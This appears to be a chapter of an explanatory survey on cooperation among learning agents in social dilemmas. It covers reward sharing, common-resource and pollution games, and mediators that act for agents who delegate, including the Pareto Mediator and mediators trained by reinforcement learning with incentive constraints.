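The self-interest level $s^*$ is the largest share of their own reward that agents can keep while every agent still prefers to cooperate. A value of 1 means no sharing is necessary. At the lowest possible value, $1/n$, each of the $n$ agents receives an equal share of the total reward, so they all have the same goal.

In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, cooperating lowers an agent's own reward by 5 and raises the other's by 7. If each agent keeps a share $s$ of its reward and gives the rest to the other, cooperating benefits an agent when $7(1-s) > 5s$, or $s < 7/12$, so each can keep up to about 58% of its reward. In the thermostat example, only an equal split brings effort to 0. Each agent's equilibrium effort is $4 - 2/s$, which is 2 when agents keep everything, 1.33 when they keep three-quarters, and 0 at $s = 1/2$, the lowest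 possible value for two agents.

The self-interest level of a grid world can't be calculated from a formula, so Willis and colleagues estimate it by training. They start with agents that have already learned to be selfish and lower $s$ in steps, training for another 9,000 episodes at each. Their estimate is the largest $s$ at which the total reward is not statistically worse than the best total they observed. Starting with selfish agents makes the test demanding, because to cooperate, the agents have to give up habits that already work for each of them. The table shows the total reward, averaged over five runs, for values of $s$ near the threshold.

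| Share of own reward kept | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| 46% | 208 | |
| 33% | 295 | 3,646 |
| 29% | 540 | 4,173 |
| 25% | 510 | 4,613 |
| 22% | 524 | 4,289 |

The estimated self-interest level is between 0.29 and 0.33 for Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Clean Up. At 0.29, an agent values an apple it picks itself 2.5 times as much as an apple picked by any one other agent. Agents thus have to care a good deal about each other, but less than at the minimum of 1/7 (about 0.14), where all apples count equally. After training with sharing, one agent in Clean Up became a full-time cleaner, picking no apples and living on its share of what the others picked.

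The Clean Up estimate depends on the statistical threshold. The total at 29% had a p-value of 0.06, and Willis and colleagues rejected anything below 0.1. With the more common cutoff of 0.05, the estimate would rise to between 0.29 and 0.33, the same range as for Commons Harvest. The result also depends on where training starts. Agents that had learned to play alone, and so had no selfish habits toward others, also became cooperative at slightly higher values of $s$, although more slowly.

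The best total that seven trained agents reach in Commons Harvest, 540, is less than one agent earns alone. With rewards fully shared, all seven would do better if six stayed out of the way and one picked the apples. Part of the lost welfare therefore comes from poor coordination, which changing the incentives does not fix. Many experiments compare selfish agents with the best trained group, which understates the price of anarchy because that group also falls short of the optimum.

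### Many populations, one resource

Mathematical models let us compare an equilibrium with the true optimum. In Vahmian and Paarporn's main model, one population follows a policy that can sustain a shared resource, and $M$ greedy populations each choose how fast to extract it. A greedy population's payoff is its extraction rate multiplied by the long-run resource level. In the simplest version, that level falls linearly with total extraction and reaches zero when total extraction is $K$. Each greedy population's best response is then half the difference between $K$ and the others' total extraction. If all choose the same rate, the equilibrium rate is $K/(M+1)$.

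The greedy populations' total payoff would be highest if they extracted $K/2$ between them. In equilibrium they extract $K \cdot M/(M+1)$, so the best total payoff divided by the equilibrium total is

$$\frac{(M+1)^2}{4M}.$$

This is 1 for a single population, 1.125 for two, about 2 for six and about 3 for ten. The loss grows with the number of users, as it did in Commons Harvest.

Vahmian and Paarporn find one symmetric equilibrium in which the resource survives, but they leave a more rigorous proof that it is unique to later work. In infinitely many other equilibria, the greedy populations destroy the resource. If the others already extract more than it can bear, no population can save it by extracting less, so none has a reason to try. All payoffs in these equilibria are zero, so the price of anarchy over all equilibria has no finite value.

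Whether the resource survives a growing number of greedy populations depends on the responsible population's incentives. If its members gain from consuming little when the resource is depleted, even when everyone else in their population does the same, the equilibrium resource level stays above a fixed positive bound however many greedy populations there are. That bound is about 9% of full abundance in one of Vahmian and Paarporn's examples and about 28% in another. Without this gain, the resource level falls toward zero as the number of greedy populations grows. Either way, each greedy population's payoff shrinks toward zero because more of them divide a limited total.

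The reassuring case is fragile because, with many populations, total extraction equals the highest rate the responsible population can offset, and any further extraction destroys the resource. At exactly this rate, the model allows a range of long-run resource levels, and Vahmian and Paarporn assume that the populations expect the highest. Learners that keep experimenting with their extraction rates would probably exceed this rate.

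### Strategies that respond to the stock

The pollution game described earlier had a fixed end, so each player could simply follow a schedule. Dockner and Long (1991), in *International Pollution Control*, a working paper that preceded the journal article Dockner and Long (1993), study a game without an end in which two countries observe the current stock of pollution. A country that emits at rate $E$ gains $AE - E^2/2$ and loses $(s/2)P^2$, where $P$ is the stock and $s$ now measures the harm it does. The stock decays at rate $k$, and the discount rate is $r$. Under cooperation and in the linear equilibrium, it settles at

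$$P^{\text{coop}} = \frac{2A(r+k)}{k(r+k)+4s}, \qquad P^{\text{linear}} = \frac{2A(r+k+m)}{(k+2m)(r+k+3m)}.$$

In the linear equilibrium, each country lowers its emissions by $m$ for every extra unit of pollution, where $m$ is the positive solution of $3m^2 + (2k+r)m = s$. The table uses $A = 10$, $k = 0.1$, $r = 0.05$ and $s = 0.055$, which give $m = 0.1$. The middle row shows the equilibrium if both countries commit to a schedule in advance.

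| Behaviour | Long-run stock | Payoff per country at that stock |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 12.8 | 1.7 |
| Emissions on a fixed schedule | 24.0 | −4.6 |
| Emissions that fall as the stock rises | 37.0 | −20.9 |

Here both countries are worse off because they can observe the stock. Each knows that if it emits more, the other will cut back, so the other country bears part of the burden of its pollution. Both therefore emit more than they would under a fixed schedule.

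Dockner and Long show that the linear equilibrium is only one of many. If emissions can depend on the stock in a nonlinear way, and the discount rate is low enough, an equilibrium can hold the stock at the cooperative level without either country having to remember what the other did or threaten it. But these strategies apply only to a limited range of starting stocks, and there are infinitely many of them, so the countries have to settle on matching ones. Dockner and Long warn against concluding that governments can leave pollution alone. Cai, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw (2026), in *Solving Nash Equilibria in Nonlinear Differential Games for Common-Pool Resources*, cite Wirl (2007), who showed that the finding requires the benefit from emissions to have a particular shape.

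*Markov-Perfect Equilibria in Differential Games* (Jaakkola and Wagener, 2026) removes the restriction on starting stocks by allowing emissions to jump at certain stock levels. In the best equilibria, the players keep pollution steady at a low level. If the stock rises slightly above that level, everyone emits a little more and pollution drifts much higher. No player wants to trigger this, so low emissions are a best response. In an example with five major powers and atmospheric carbon, the best equilibrium closes between 50% and 100% of the welfare gap between the linear equilibrium and the optimum.

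Some of their other equilibria are worse than the linear one when the stock is already high. If many small countries all emit heavily, none of them can bring the stock down alone, so each keeps emitting heavily. Jaakkola and Wagener also note that all their equilibria include starting points from which the players would rather renegotiate. After someone has crossed the threshold, for instance, everyone might prefer to return to low emissions. If the players expect this, the threat of high emissions no longer deters them from crossing.

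A similar benefit appears in models of lakes that can tip from clear to polluted when too much phosphorus runs in from farms. Cai and colleagues review a case in which users who commit to schedules can end up with either a healthy or a polluted lake, depending on its initial state. When the users respond to the current phosphorus level instead, one equilibrium leads to a healthy lake whatever its initial state. Cai and colleagues extend the model to include phosphorus in the mud and again find an equilibrium that can be close to the cooperative solution.

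Economists derived or computed all these strategies rather than having agents learn them by trial and error. Cai and colleagues warn that value function iteration, a standard way to compute optimal policies, can fail to converge when a game has several equilibria. Their own method may find one equilibrium without showing whether a better one exists. Wang and colleagues' Q-learners could not use these strategies because they did not observe the resource.

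### When repetition or punishment supports cooperation

The agents in the learning trace respond only to the previous round and ignore how their pushes affect later rounds. With memory and some patience, they could cooperate as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each agent would leave the temperature alone until the other pushes, and then use the equilibrium effort of 2 forever. An agent that deviates gains 2/3 once and then loses 2 in every later round. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if $2\gamma/(1-\gamma) \ge 2/3$, which means a discount factor $\gamma$ of at least 1/4. The threshold in the prisoner's dilemma was 5/7, because the gain from defecting there is larger relative to the loss from punishment.

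Permanent punishment works badly for agents that explore. If each of two agents pushes at random in 5% of rounds, the first accidental push happens after about ten rounds on average, and both are then stuck at −3. Punishing for a single round and then returning to cooperation is enough to deter pushing if $\gamma$ is at least 1/3, and it lets the agents recover from accidents. But the agents still have to discover this strategy. An agent learns that pushing lowers its return only if the other already punishes pushing reliably, and the other has little reason to learn to punish before it has seen punishment work.

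*Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (2023) concludes from earlier experiments that groups of reinforcement learners cannot avoid the tragedy of the commons without a safeguard against exploiters, such as learned punishment or reputation. *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal* (2021) points out that people, by contrast, have repeatedly organised themselves to preserve common resources without outside incentives, for example by setting rules about who harvests when.

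In later work by Willis and colleagues, groups of two to four selfish agents preserved the apples in Commons Harvest without sharing rewards, so the claim about learners is too strong. These agents had the advantage of starting alone and meeting others gradually, and the same training failed with groups of five or more.

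## Mediators that act for agents who delegate

In a repeated game, agents can sustain cooperation by threatening to punish defection in later rounds, but this requires memory, patience and a way to discover the strategy. A mediator can make a similar threat within a single round, because its actions can depend on who has delegated.

### What the mediator announces

Tennenholtz's *Game-Theoretic Recommendations* summarises the theory of strong mediated equilibrium that he developed with Monderer. The mediator is reliable, meaning it does exactly what it has announced, and agents delegate by sending it a message. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz's *Group Dominant Strategies* describes the announcement as a conditional contract that each agent may sign or refuse. The paper also rules out fines and bans on actions, since a mediator with those powers could bring about any outcome.

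The contract has to cover every coalition that might form. Davis, Liben-Nowell and colleagues, in *Mediated Equilibria in Load-Balancing Games*, define a mediator as a set of probability distributions $\psi_T$, one for each coalition $T$, over the joint actions of its members. Three agents can form seven coalitions, so their mediator needs seven distributions. If the agents in $T$ delegate and the others play $a_{-T}$, agent $i$ expects

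$$\sum_{a_T} \psi_T(a_T)\, u_i(a_T, a_{-T}).$$

Delegating thus becomes one more action in an enlarged game. A mediated equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of that game in which every agent delegates. In this version, which Monderer and Tennenholtz call a "minimal mediator", agents tell the mediator only that they are delegating. Other mediators accept more detailed messages.

### The mediated prisoner's dilemma

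Suppose a mediator in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates for both agents if both delegate, and defects for an agent that delegates alone. With the payoffs used earlier, the enlarged game is as follows.

| | Second agent defects | Second agent cooperates | Second agent delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent defects | 0, 0 | 7, −5 | 0, 0 |
| First agent cooperates | −5, 7 | 2, 2 | −5, 7 |
| First agent delegates | 0, 0 | 7, −5 | 2, 2 |

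If both agents delegate, each gets 2. If one refuses while the other delegates, the one that refuses faces a defector and gets at most 0, so both delegating is an equilibrium. This holds however little the agents care about the future, whereas cooperation in the repeated game required a discount factor of at least 5/7.

The threat depends on what the mediator does when only one agent delegates. If the mediator cooperated on that agent's behalf, the other agent could refuse to delegate, defect and get 7 instead of 2.

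Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, since an agent whose partner defects gets 0 whether it defects or delegates. But an agent never gets less by delegating than by defecting or cooperating, and when its partner also delegates, it gets 2 more than it would by defecting. So an agent that is unsure what its partner will do has a reason to delegate.

### What is proved for symmetric games

In a symmetric game, all agents have the same actions, and two agents that swap actions also swap payoffs. According to Davis and colleagues, a theorem by Monderer and Tennenholtz implies that every symmetric game has a mediated equilibrium with the highest possible total payoff.

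One of their examples, here with ten agents, shows the method. Each agent has a job to run on one of two machines. The first machine delays every job by 1.1, however many jobs use it. The second causes no delay for up to nine jobs, but delays each by 1 if all ten use it. Every agent prefers the second machine whatever the others do, so without a mediator all ten use it and the total delay is 10. If all ten delegate, the mediator picks one job at random for the first machine and sends the rest to the second, which gives a total delay of 1.1 and an expected delay of 0.11 per job. If anyone refuses, the mediator sends all the delegators' jobs to the second machine, and the refuser waits at least 1.

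A similar lottery works in any symmetric game. Let $W^*$ be the highest total payoff for $n$ agents. When everyone delegates, the mediator assigns the roles in the best outcome at random, so each agent expects $W^*/n$. If a single agent refuses, the mediator must hold that agent's expected payoff to at most this amount. If it knows the probabilities with which the refuser picks its actions, it can have every delegator independently use the same probabilities. By symmetry, all $n$ agents then expect the same payoff, and since the total cannot exceed $W^*$, the refuser expects at most $W^*/n$.

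The mediator does not know these probabilities, but it does not need to. If the coalition has a response to each set of probabilities that holds the refuser to $W^*/n$, then it also has one randomised response that does so against all of them. This follows from von Neumann's minimax theorem for two-player zero-sum games, with the refuser and the coalition as the two players.

### Refusals by groups

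In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its behaviour alone. In a strong equilibrium, which Aumann introduced in 1959, no group of agents can change their actions together so that every member gains. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is not a strong equilibrium, because both agents would gain by switching to cooperation. When a mediator is available, delegation by both agents is a strong equilibrium, since no outcome gives both a payoff above 2. A strong equilibrium of the game with a mediator is called a strong mediated equilibrium.

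Strong equilibria rarely exist in ordinary games. With mediators, Tennenholtz reports two results for symmetric games:

- If $k! = 1 \cdot 2 \cdots k$ divides the number of agents, some mediated equilibrium has the highest possible total payoff and resists every group of up to $k$ agents. If $k!$ does not divide the number of agents, an equilibrium that resists these groups may or may not exist.
- If the game is balanced, some mediated equilibrium has the highest possible total payoff and resists groups of any size. "Balanced" means that the game has a non-empty core, which is roughly a division of payoffs that no group can improve on by itself.

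Any number of agents is divisible by 1! = 1, so protection against a lone refuser is always possible. Protection against pairs is guaranteed when the number of agents is even, and against groups of up to three when it is a multiple of six. Tennenholtz points out that the Israeli parliament has 120 = 5! members, so the guarantee covers groups of up to five. The Commons Harvest and Clean Up experiments use seven agents, so even if those games were symmetric and lasted one round, the divisibility result would guarantee protection only against a lone refuser.

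The copying argument shows why divisibility matters. If two agents refuse together, the mediator can have the rest copy them in pairs, but one agent is left over when the total is odd. Suppose three agents each name one of the others, and two that name each other get 1 each. A mediator that matches a random pair gives each agent 2/3 on average. A lone refuser gets 0, because the mediator matches the other two. But two agents that refuse together can name each other and get 1 each. If the mediator always matched the same two agents, no group could make all its members better off by refusing, but the third agent would get 0.

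### When agents differ

Without symmetry, a mediator may be unable to reach the highest total welfare. In an example from Davis and colleagues, two jobs have sizes 1 and 2.41. The delay on a fast machine equals the total size of the jobs there, and the delay on a slow machine is 3.83 times that total. The sum of the delays, weighted by job size, is lowest (9.7) when the small job uses the slow machine and the large job uses the fast one.

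The small job would then wait 3.83. If its owner refuses and uses the fast machine, it waits at most 3.41, even if the mediator sends the large job there too, so no available threat is severe enough to make the owner accept the slow machine. The mediator could compensate by sometimes sending the large job to the slow machine instead, but the extra delay would cancel the saving. In the best mediated equilibrium, both jobs use the fast machine and the weighted delay is 11.7, about 21% above the minimum. Davis and colleagues also show that mediators do not improve on Nash equilibria in the worst case if a machine's delay can rise with load in any way.

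Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz, in *Routing Mediators*, study a wider class of games with a different goal. Agents may differ in size, but they have the same actions, and those that choose the same action get the same payoff. A mediator that sees everyone's actions can make the outcome that is best for the worst-off agent a strong equilibrium. In the example with two jobs, both use the fast machine, which treats the two owners equally but does not minimize total delay.

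### Delegation in the thermostat example

Without a mediator, the thermostat agents get −3 each in equilibrium, though they would get −1 each if neither pushed. A mediator could set both pushes to 0 if both agents delegate. If only one delegates, the mediator would play that agent's push from that equilibrium, which is 2 for agent 1 and −2 for agent 2.

If agent 2 delegates, agent 1 gets −1 by delegating too. If agent 1 refuses, it faces a push of −2, and its best response, 2, gives it −3. The same holds with the roles reversed, so delegation by both is an equilibrium. The equilibrium is also strong, because the total payoff cannot exceed −2, so the agents cannot both get more than −1.

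The old equilibrium also remains. If agent 1 refuses to delegate and pushes by 2, agent 2 gets −3 whether it delegates or pushes by −2 itself. Neither agent gains by being the only one to delegate, so they still have to coordinate. This need not be hard, because agent 2 does better by delegating if there is any chance that agent 1 will too. If agent 1 delegates with probability $p$ and otherwise pushes by 2, agent 2 expects $-3 + 2p$ from delegating and $-3$ from pushing by −2.

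*Making a Nash Equilibrium Resilient to Coalitions* (Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2024) shows that a designer can address both multiple equilibria and collusion more directly, by expanding the agents' action sets. The designer must control the game itself, whereas a mediator only offers its services.

The choice of threat affects how risky delegation is. If the mediator pushes against a refuser with effort $e$, the refuser's best payoff is $-(1+e)^2/3$, so any effort above $\sqrt{3} - 1 \approx 0.73$ deters refusal. But with an effort of 0.73, the payoff of an agent that delegated alone at the old equilibrium would drop from −3 to −5.4. The agent would lose nothing if the mediator pushed with the old equilibrium effort instead.

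Delegating can still be worse than refusing if the other agent behaves differently. If agent 1 refuses but leaves the temperature alone, agent 2 gets −1 by doing the same but −3 by delegating, because the mediator cools the room by two degrees. A mediator that sees agent 1's push can avoid this by playing agent 2's best response to it. Delegating is then at least as good for agent 2 as refusing, whatever agent 1 does. An agent that refuses can exploit this predictable response, but it gets at most −2.3 (with a push of 10/11), which is worse than −1.

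Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz look for mediators that make delegation best for every group of agents, whatever the agents outside the group do. They find that seeing the refusers' actions generally matters, because the prisoner's dilemma is essentially the only game where a mediator can achieve this by knowing only who has delegated. To see those actions before it acts, a mediator needs a special position, such as that of a router that carries all the agents' messages. Even then, it cannot generally make delegation best for every group in job scheduling, network design or zero-sum games.

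### The Punishing Mediator

McAleer, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator*, call a common design in this literature the "Punishing Mediator". If everyone delegates, the mediator maximises the total payoff. If anyone refuses, it chooses the delegators' actions to minimise the refusers' total payoff, regardless of how much this lowers the delegators' own payoffs.

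In the prisoner's dilemma, this is the same as defecting for a lone delegator, but in the thermostat example it is extreme. Suppose no push may exceed 10 in either direction, and agent 1 refuses to delegate and pushes by +2 while agent 2 delegates. Overheating the room hurts agent 1 most, so the mediator has agent 2 push by +10, and the temperature reaches 12. Agent 1 gets −123, and agent 2, which prefers a cooler room, gets −219.

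In equilibrium, everyone delegates and the mediator never carries out its threat to punish agents that don't. But learners try delegation at different times. If each agent independently delegates half the time, two agents both delegate in 25% of rounds, while ten all delegate in only about 0.1%. In all other rounds, the mediator uses any agent that delegates to punish those that don't, so an agent may learn to stop delegating before it has seen the benefit of everyone delegating.

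### The Pareto Mediator

The alternative that McAleer and colleagues propose never punishes. It works as follows:

1. Every agent submits an action from the original game and states whether it delegates.
2. If fewer than two agents delegate, everyone's submitted action is final.
3. Otherwise, the mediator calculates what each delegator would get if everyone played their submitted actions. This is the delegator's fallback payoff.
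4. Keeping the refusers' actions fixed, the mediator searches for joint actions that give every delegator at least its fallback payoff. Among these, it plays the one with the highest total for the delegators.

With $D$ for the set of delegators, $a$ for the submitted actions and $a'$ for the actions played, the mediator solves

$$\max_{a'} \sum_{i \in D} u_i(a') \quad \text{subject to} \quad u_i(a') \ge u_i(a) \text{ for } i \in D, \quad a'_j = a_j \text{ for } j \notin D.$$

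In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose both agents delegate and submit defection. Their fallback payoffs are both 0, so the mediator replaces mutual defection with mutual cooperation and each gets 2. If one submits cooperation and the other defection, the fallback payoffs are −5 and 7. No other outcome gives the defector 7, so the mediator changes nothing.

For two agents, McAleer and colleagues prove that submitting an action and delegating is never worse than playing the same action without delegating. If the other agent refuses to delegate, nothing changes, and if it delegates, the fallback payoff is guaranteed. They also prove that if both agents delegate in a pure equilibrium (one without randomisation), the total payoff is at least as high as in any pure equilibrium of the original game. Their introduction omits the condition that both delegate, but the second result requires it. In the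 stag hunt, both agents can refuse and hunt hares in equilibrium, for a total of 6, although the original game has an equilibrium with a total of 8.

The first guarantee fails with three or more agents, and refusing to delegate can even be the better choice whatever the others do. One reason is free-riding. Suppose each of three agents can pay 10 to give every agent, itself included, a benefit of 6. An agent that pays alone loses 4, so nobody pays. If all three delegate and submit "don't pay", the mediator has them all pay and each gets $18 - 10 = 8$. But if one refuses and doesn't pay, the other two still gain by both paying. They get 2 each, while the refuser gets 12. In equilibrium, two agents delegate and the third refuses, for a total of 16 out of a possible 24. The Punishing Mediator would stop the two delegators from paying, so the refuser would get 0. All three delegating is then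 an equilibrium, with the full total of 24.

The fallback guarantee can also block a large gain in welfare. If the submitted actions give two delegators payoffs of 3 and 0, the mediator cannot move to an outcome that gives them 2 and 5, even though the total would rise from 3 to 7. The second agent could compensate the first if payments were possible. McAleer and colleagues leave such payments to future work.

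### Submitting an action for its fallback

A submitted action guarantees a payoff even if the mediator never plays it, so an agent can gain by choosing an action for its guarantee. This happens in the prisoner's dilemma equilibrium with delegation, where both agents submit defection and end up cooperating. An agent that honestly submitted cooperation would get −5, because its partner would be guaranteed 7.

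In the thermostat example, suppose both agents delegate and submit a push of 0. Each gets −1. If agent 1 submits a push of 2/3 instead, its fallback rises to −1/3, and the mediator must give it at least that much. The highest total the mediator can then reach leaves agent 2 with about −2.1. Agent 1 gains 0.67, while the total falls from −2 to −2.4.

Agent 2 can defend itself by also submitting a push. Once each agent submits a push of at least 0.73 toward its own target, neither can secure a fallback above −1, and the mediator sets both pushes to 0. It is therefore an equilibrium for both agents to submit their old equilibrium pushes and delegate, and each gets −1. Manipulation does no lasting harm here because the two agents' threats cancel out.

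McAleer and colleagues point out that the mediator avoids the impossibility results of social choice theory because it doesn't ask agents to report their preferences truthfully. Agents can still manipulate the mediator through the actions they submit. Even so, their second theorem shows that total welfare in pure equilibria with two delegators is at least as high as in any pure equilibrium of the original game. The theorem does not limit how unequally the agents share that total.

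### How learning agents respond

McAleer and colleagues tested both mediators with agents that learn by trial and error. In small one-round games with random payoffs between 0 and 1, the Punishing Mediator could match the Pareto Mediator when there were two agents with two actions each. It did worse as the number of agents or actions grew, and very few agents delegated to it in games with many actions.

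In a larger version of the matching game, with random rewards for each match, the Pareto Mediator paired up delegators that had no partner. Its advantage over the original game grew with the number of agents, because two agents in a larger group are less likely to name each other by chance.

The restaurant game tests a mediator that does not know the agents' payoffs. Agents reserve tables at 300 restaurants, each with room for one to ten guests. If a restaurant has too many reservations, its guests' expected payoffs shrink in proportion. The mediator uses Yelp reviews to estimate how much each agent likes each restaurant, and moves delegators to free tables at restaurants it expects them to like at least as much as their own choice. When these estimates were correct, the total payoff was nearly as high as under a central planner that assigned everyone a table.

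The researchers then added private tastes that outweighed the estimates. The Pareto Mediator still did better than the original game and the Punishing Mediator, and much better than the planner, which often sent agents to restaurants they disliked. An agent that the mediator serves badly can stop delegating, but it may get a few bad meals first, because the fallback guarantee covers only estimated payoffs.

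The last test used a two-agent version of Clean Up. At the start of each episode, an agent could delegate all its actions for that episode. With the Pareto Mediator, the agents learned to delegate every time, and both the average reward and the worse-off agent's reward were much higher than without a mediator. With the Punishing Mediator, the agents never learned to delegate. The average reward was similar to the original game's, but the worse-off agent got much less.

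This version of the Pareto Mediator does not check fallback payoffs. When both agents delegate, it plays a joint policy that the researchers had trained to maximise total reward, which could leave one agent with less than its fallback payoff. The lower-earning agent still received a high reward, which suggests that this did not happen here. The test had only two agents, so it did not cover the free-riding that becomes possible with three. Researchers have since trained mediators alongside the agents by reinforcement learning, and have used language models to propose mediators.

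## Training a mediator alongside the agents

The mediators described so far follow a plan worked out in advance. Such a plan is easy to find in the prisoner's dilemma, but in a game with many states, nobody may know which joint actions give the highest welfare or which threats would stop agents from refusing the mediator. Ivanov and colleagues therefore train the mediator by reinforcement learning at the same time as the agents.

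### The Markov mediator

As before, each agent has an extra action, which is to delegate to the mediator (Ivanov and colleagues say "commit"). The mediator acts for the coalition $C$ of agents that delegate, and its reward is the sum of their rewards, excluding those of agents that refuse. A decision to delegate lasts for $k$ steps, where $k$ is called the commitment window. With $k = 1$, agents decide again at every step, and Ivanov and colleagues call the mediator a Markov mediator.

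The agents learn separately, each from its own reward, and share no network parameters, although sharing them is common in this field. If they shared parameters, the agents might cooperate only because any attempt to exploit the others would appear in all of them at once.

Like the agents, the mediator has an actor and a critic. The actor needs a separate policy for each coalition, and a single neural network represents all of these policies. The network takes as input one member's observation, that member's number, and the list of agents that have delegated. The mediator draws each member's action separately because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the size of the coalition (ten agents with two actions each have 1,024). This makes training feasible but rules out some useful plans. For example, the mediator cannot pick exactly one of ten jobs at random for the slower machine,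 as the scheduling lottery described earlier requires.

The critic estimates the value of the current situation to every agent, inside or outside the coalition. Its inputs are all the agents' observations and the coalition. To estimate what agent 1 would have earned by refusing, the algorithm gives the critic the same observations with agent 1 removed from the coalition. The difference between the two estimates is what agent 1 gains by delegating.

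The critic learns only from coalitions that form, so it depends on agents sometimes refusing to delegate. If three agents each delegate 99% of the time, agent 1 is the only one missing in about 1% of rounds, so the critic has little data on that case.

### The naive objective

The simplest goal for the mediator is to maximise the total payoff of whatever coalition has formed. When it chooses actions for member $i$, it solves

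$$\max_{\pi_i^M} \sum_{j \in C} V_j(o_j, C),$$

where $\pi_i^M$ is its policy for that member and $V_j(o_j, C)$ is the value to agent $j$, given its observation $o_j$ and the coalition. Ivanov and colleagues call this mediator naive because it ignores whether agents would rather refuse.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the naive objective is enough for the mediator to learn the right threat, because defection is best for a lone delegator and mutual cooperation is best for two. Over 50 training runs, agents without a mediator cooperated less than 1% of the time. With the naive mediator, they delegated about 96% of the time. The mediator cooperated in 98% of cases when both agents had delegated and in at most 1% when only one had.

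The same objective should work in the thermostat example, since it leads to the plan worked out earlier. The mediator makes no pushes when both agents delegate, and if one refuses, it makes the old equilibrium push against that agent.

A naive mediator, which maximizes the agents' total reward, fails when the highest total comes at one agent's expense. Ivanov and colleagues show this with a modified prisoner's dilemma in which mutual defection gives each agent 1, mutual cooperation gives each 2, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other gets 0. The second agent can also choose "sacrifice", which gives the first agent 5 and the second 0. If both agents delegate, the naive mediator chooses the sacrifice because 5 is the highest total. The second agent can get 1 by refusing to delegate and defecting, so in training it delegated only 0.2% of the time, and the agents were no better off than without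 a mediator.

### Two constraints

Ivanov and colleagues add two constraints to the naive objective. The incentive-compatibility constraint requires that an agent in the coalition expects at least as much as it would get outside:

$$\mathbb{E}_{C \ni i}\left[V_i(o_i, C)\right] \ge \mathbb{E}_{C \ni i}\left[V_i(o_i, C \setminus \{i\})\right].$$

The encouragement constraint requires that an agent outside the coalition expects no more than it would get by joining:

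$$\mathbb{E}_{C \not\ni i}\left[V_i(o_i, C \cup \{i\})\right] \ge \mathbb{E}_{C \not\ni i}\left[V_i(o_i, C)\right].$$

Both compare delegating with refusing, but the mediator meets the first by treating members better and the second by making the coalition less useful to outsiders.

The constraints hold on average over coalitions, because agents decide whether to delegate before they know who else will. Once the coalition has formed, an agent can therefore find that the other choice would have been better for it. The mediator can always satisfy both constraints by copying what the agents would have done on their own, since delegating then makes no difference. But a policy that satisfies the constraints may not raise welfare.

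Ivanov and colleagues argue that the encouragement constraint always holds with two agents, since a mediator acting for one agent alone does nothing to benefit the other. This is true in the prisoner's dilemma but not in every game. In a game of chicken, for example, suppose two agents get 4 each if both yield and 0 each if neither does. If only one yields, it gets 1 and the other gets 5. The naive mediator has both yield when both delegate. If agent 1 refuses to delegate and never yields, the mediator's best action for agent 2 is still to yield. Agent 1 then gets 5 instead of 4, so it prefers not to delegate.

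### How the mediator learns to respect the constraints

A standard way to maximise something under constraints is to give each constraint a weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, and add the weighted constraints to the objective. Let $\lambda_i$ be the weight on member $i$'s incentive-compatibility constraint and $\mu_j$ the weight on outsider $j$'s encouragement constraint. When the mediator acts for member $i$, it then maximises the long-run total of

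$$\sum_{j \in C} r_j + \lambda_i r_i - \sum_{j \notin C} \mu_j r_j.$$

The first constraint gives extra weight to the member's own reward, and the second gives negative weight to outsiders' rewards. A very large $\mu_j$ would produce the Punishing Mediator described earlier. Ivanov and colleagues stress that the purpose is to make members cooperate less often while someone refuses, not to punish outsiders.

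The algorithm adjusts the weights during training. If the critic estimates that an agent does better outside the coalition, the relevant weight rises, and if the agent does better inside, the weight falls:

$$\log \lambda_i \leftarrow \log \lambda_i - \alpha\left[\hat V_i(o, C) - \hat V_i(o, C \setminus \{i\})\right],$$

$$\log \mu_j \leftarrow \log \mu_j - \alpha\left[\hat V_j(o, C \cup \{j\}) - \hat V_j(o, C)\right].$$

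Here $\alpha$ is a learning rate, $o$ is all the agents' observations, and the logarithm keeps the weights positive. With a longer commitment window, the bracket becomes a discounted sum over the steps in the window. In principle the right weight can differ between observations, but Ivanov and colleagues use a single number per agent for each constraint.

In the game with the sacrifice, the mediator's objective is $4 + 2\lambda$ for mutual cooperation and 5 for the sacrifice, where $\lambda$ is the second agent's weight. The first agent gains so much by delegating that its own weight becomes negligible. If $\lambda$ is below 1/2, the mediator chooses the sacrifice, the second agent would do better by not delegating, and $\lambda$ rises. If $\lambda$ is above 1/2, the mediator chooses mutual cooperation, the second agent gains by delegating, and $\lambda$ falls. At 1/2 the two outcomes tie,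 so the mediator can mix them. An equal mixture gives the first agent 3.5 on average and the second agent 1, the same as it gets by not delegating.

The trained mediator came close to this. It chose mutual cooperation 60% of the time and the sacrifice 40%, which left the second agent slightly better off than if it had refused. Both agents delegated at least 98% of the time. Their total payoff was about 4.35, compared with 2 for mutual defection and 4.5 for the equal mixture. For this game, the mediator chose one joint action instead of drawing the two agents' actions separately.

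### Free-riding on a coalition

With three or more agents, free-riding becomes possible, as it did with the Pareto Mediator. Ivanov and colleagues study it in a public good game. Each of three agents can contribute 1. The game doubles the contributions and divides the result equally among all three, so agent $i$'s net payoff is

$$r_i = \tfrac{2}{3}(c_1 + c_2 + c_3) - c_i,$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if agent $i$ contributes and 0 otherwise. A contribution costs an agent 1 and returns only 2/3 to it, so without a mediator nobody contributes. If all three contributed, each would get 1.

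The naive mediator contributes for any coalition of two or more. For a coalition of two, each contribution costs 1 and returns 4/3 to the members together. Each member gets $4/3 - 1 = 1/3$, and the third agent gets 4/3 without contributing. It would get only 1 by joining, so it stays out. Neither member wants to leave, because the mediator would not contribute for the remaining member and both would get 0. The equilibrium therefore has two delegators and one free rider.

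A constrained mediator can remove the incentive to free-ride by contributing less often for a coalition of two. If it contributes with probability $p$, the free rider expects a payoff of $4p/3$. At $p = 0.75$, this equals the payoff of 1 that the agent would get by joining. The two members then expect 0.25 each instead of 1/3. A higher $p$ would make free-riding more profitable than joining, and a lower one would reduce the members' payoffs more than necessary.

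With $p = 0.75$, an agent never does worse by delegating than by refusing and keeping its money. Both choices give it 1 if both other agents delegate and 0 if neither does. If only one of them delegates, delegating gives it 0.25 and refusing gives it 0.

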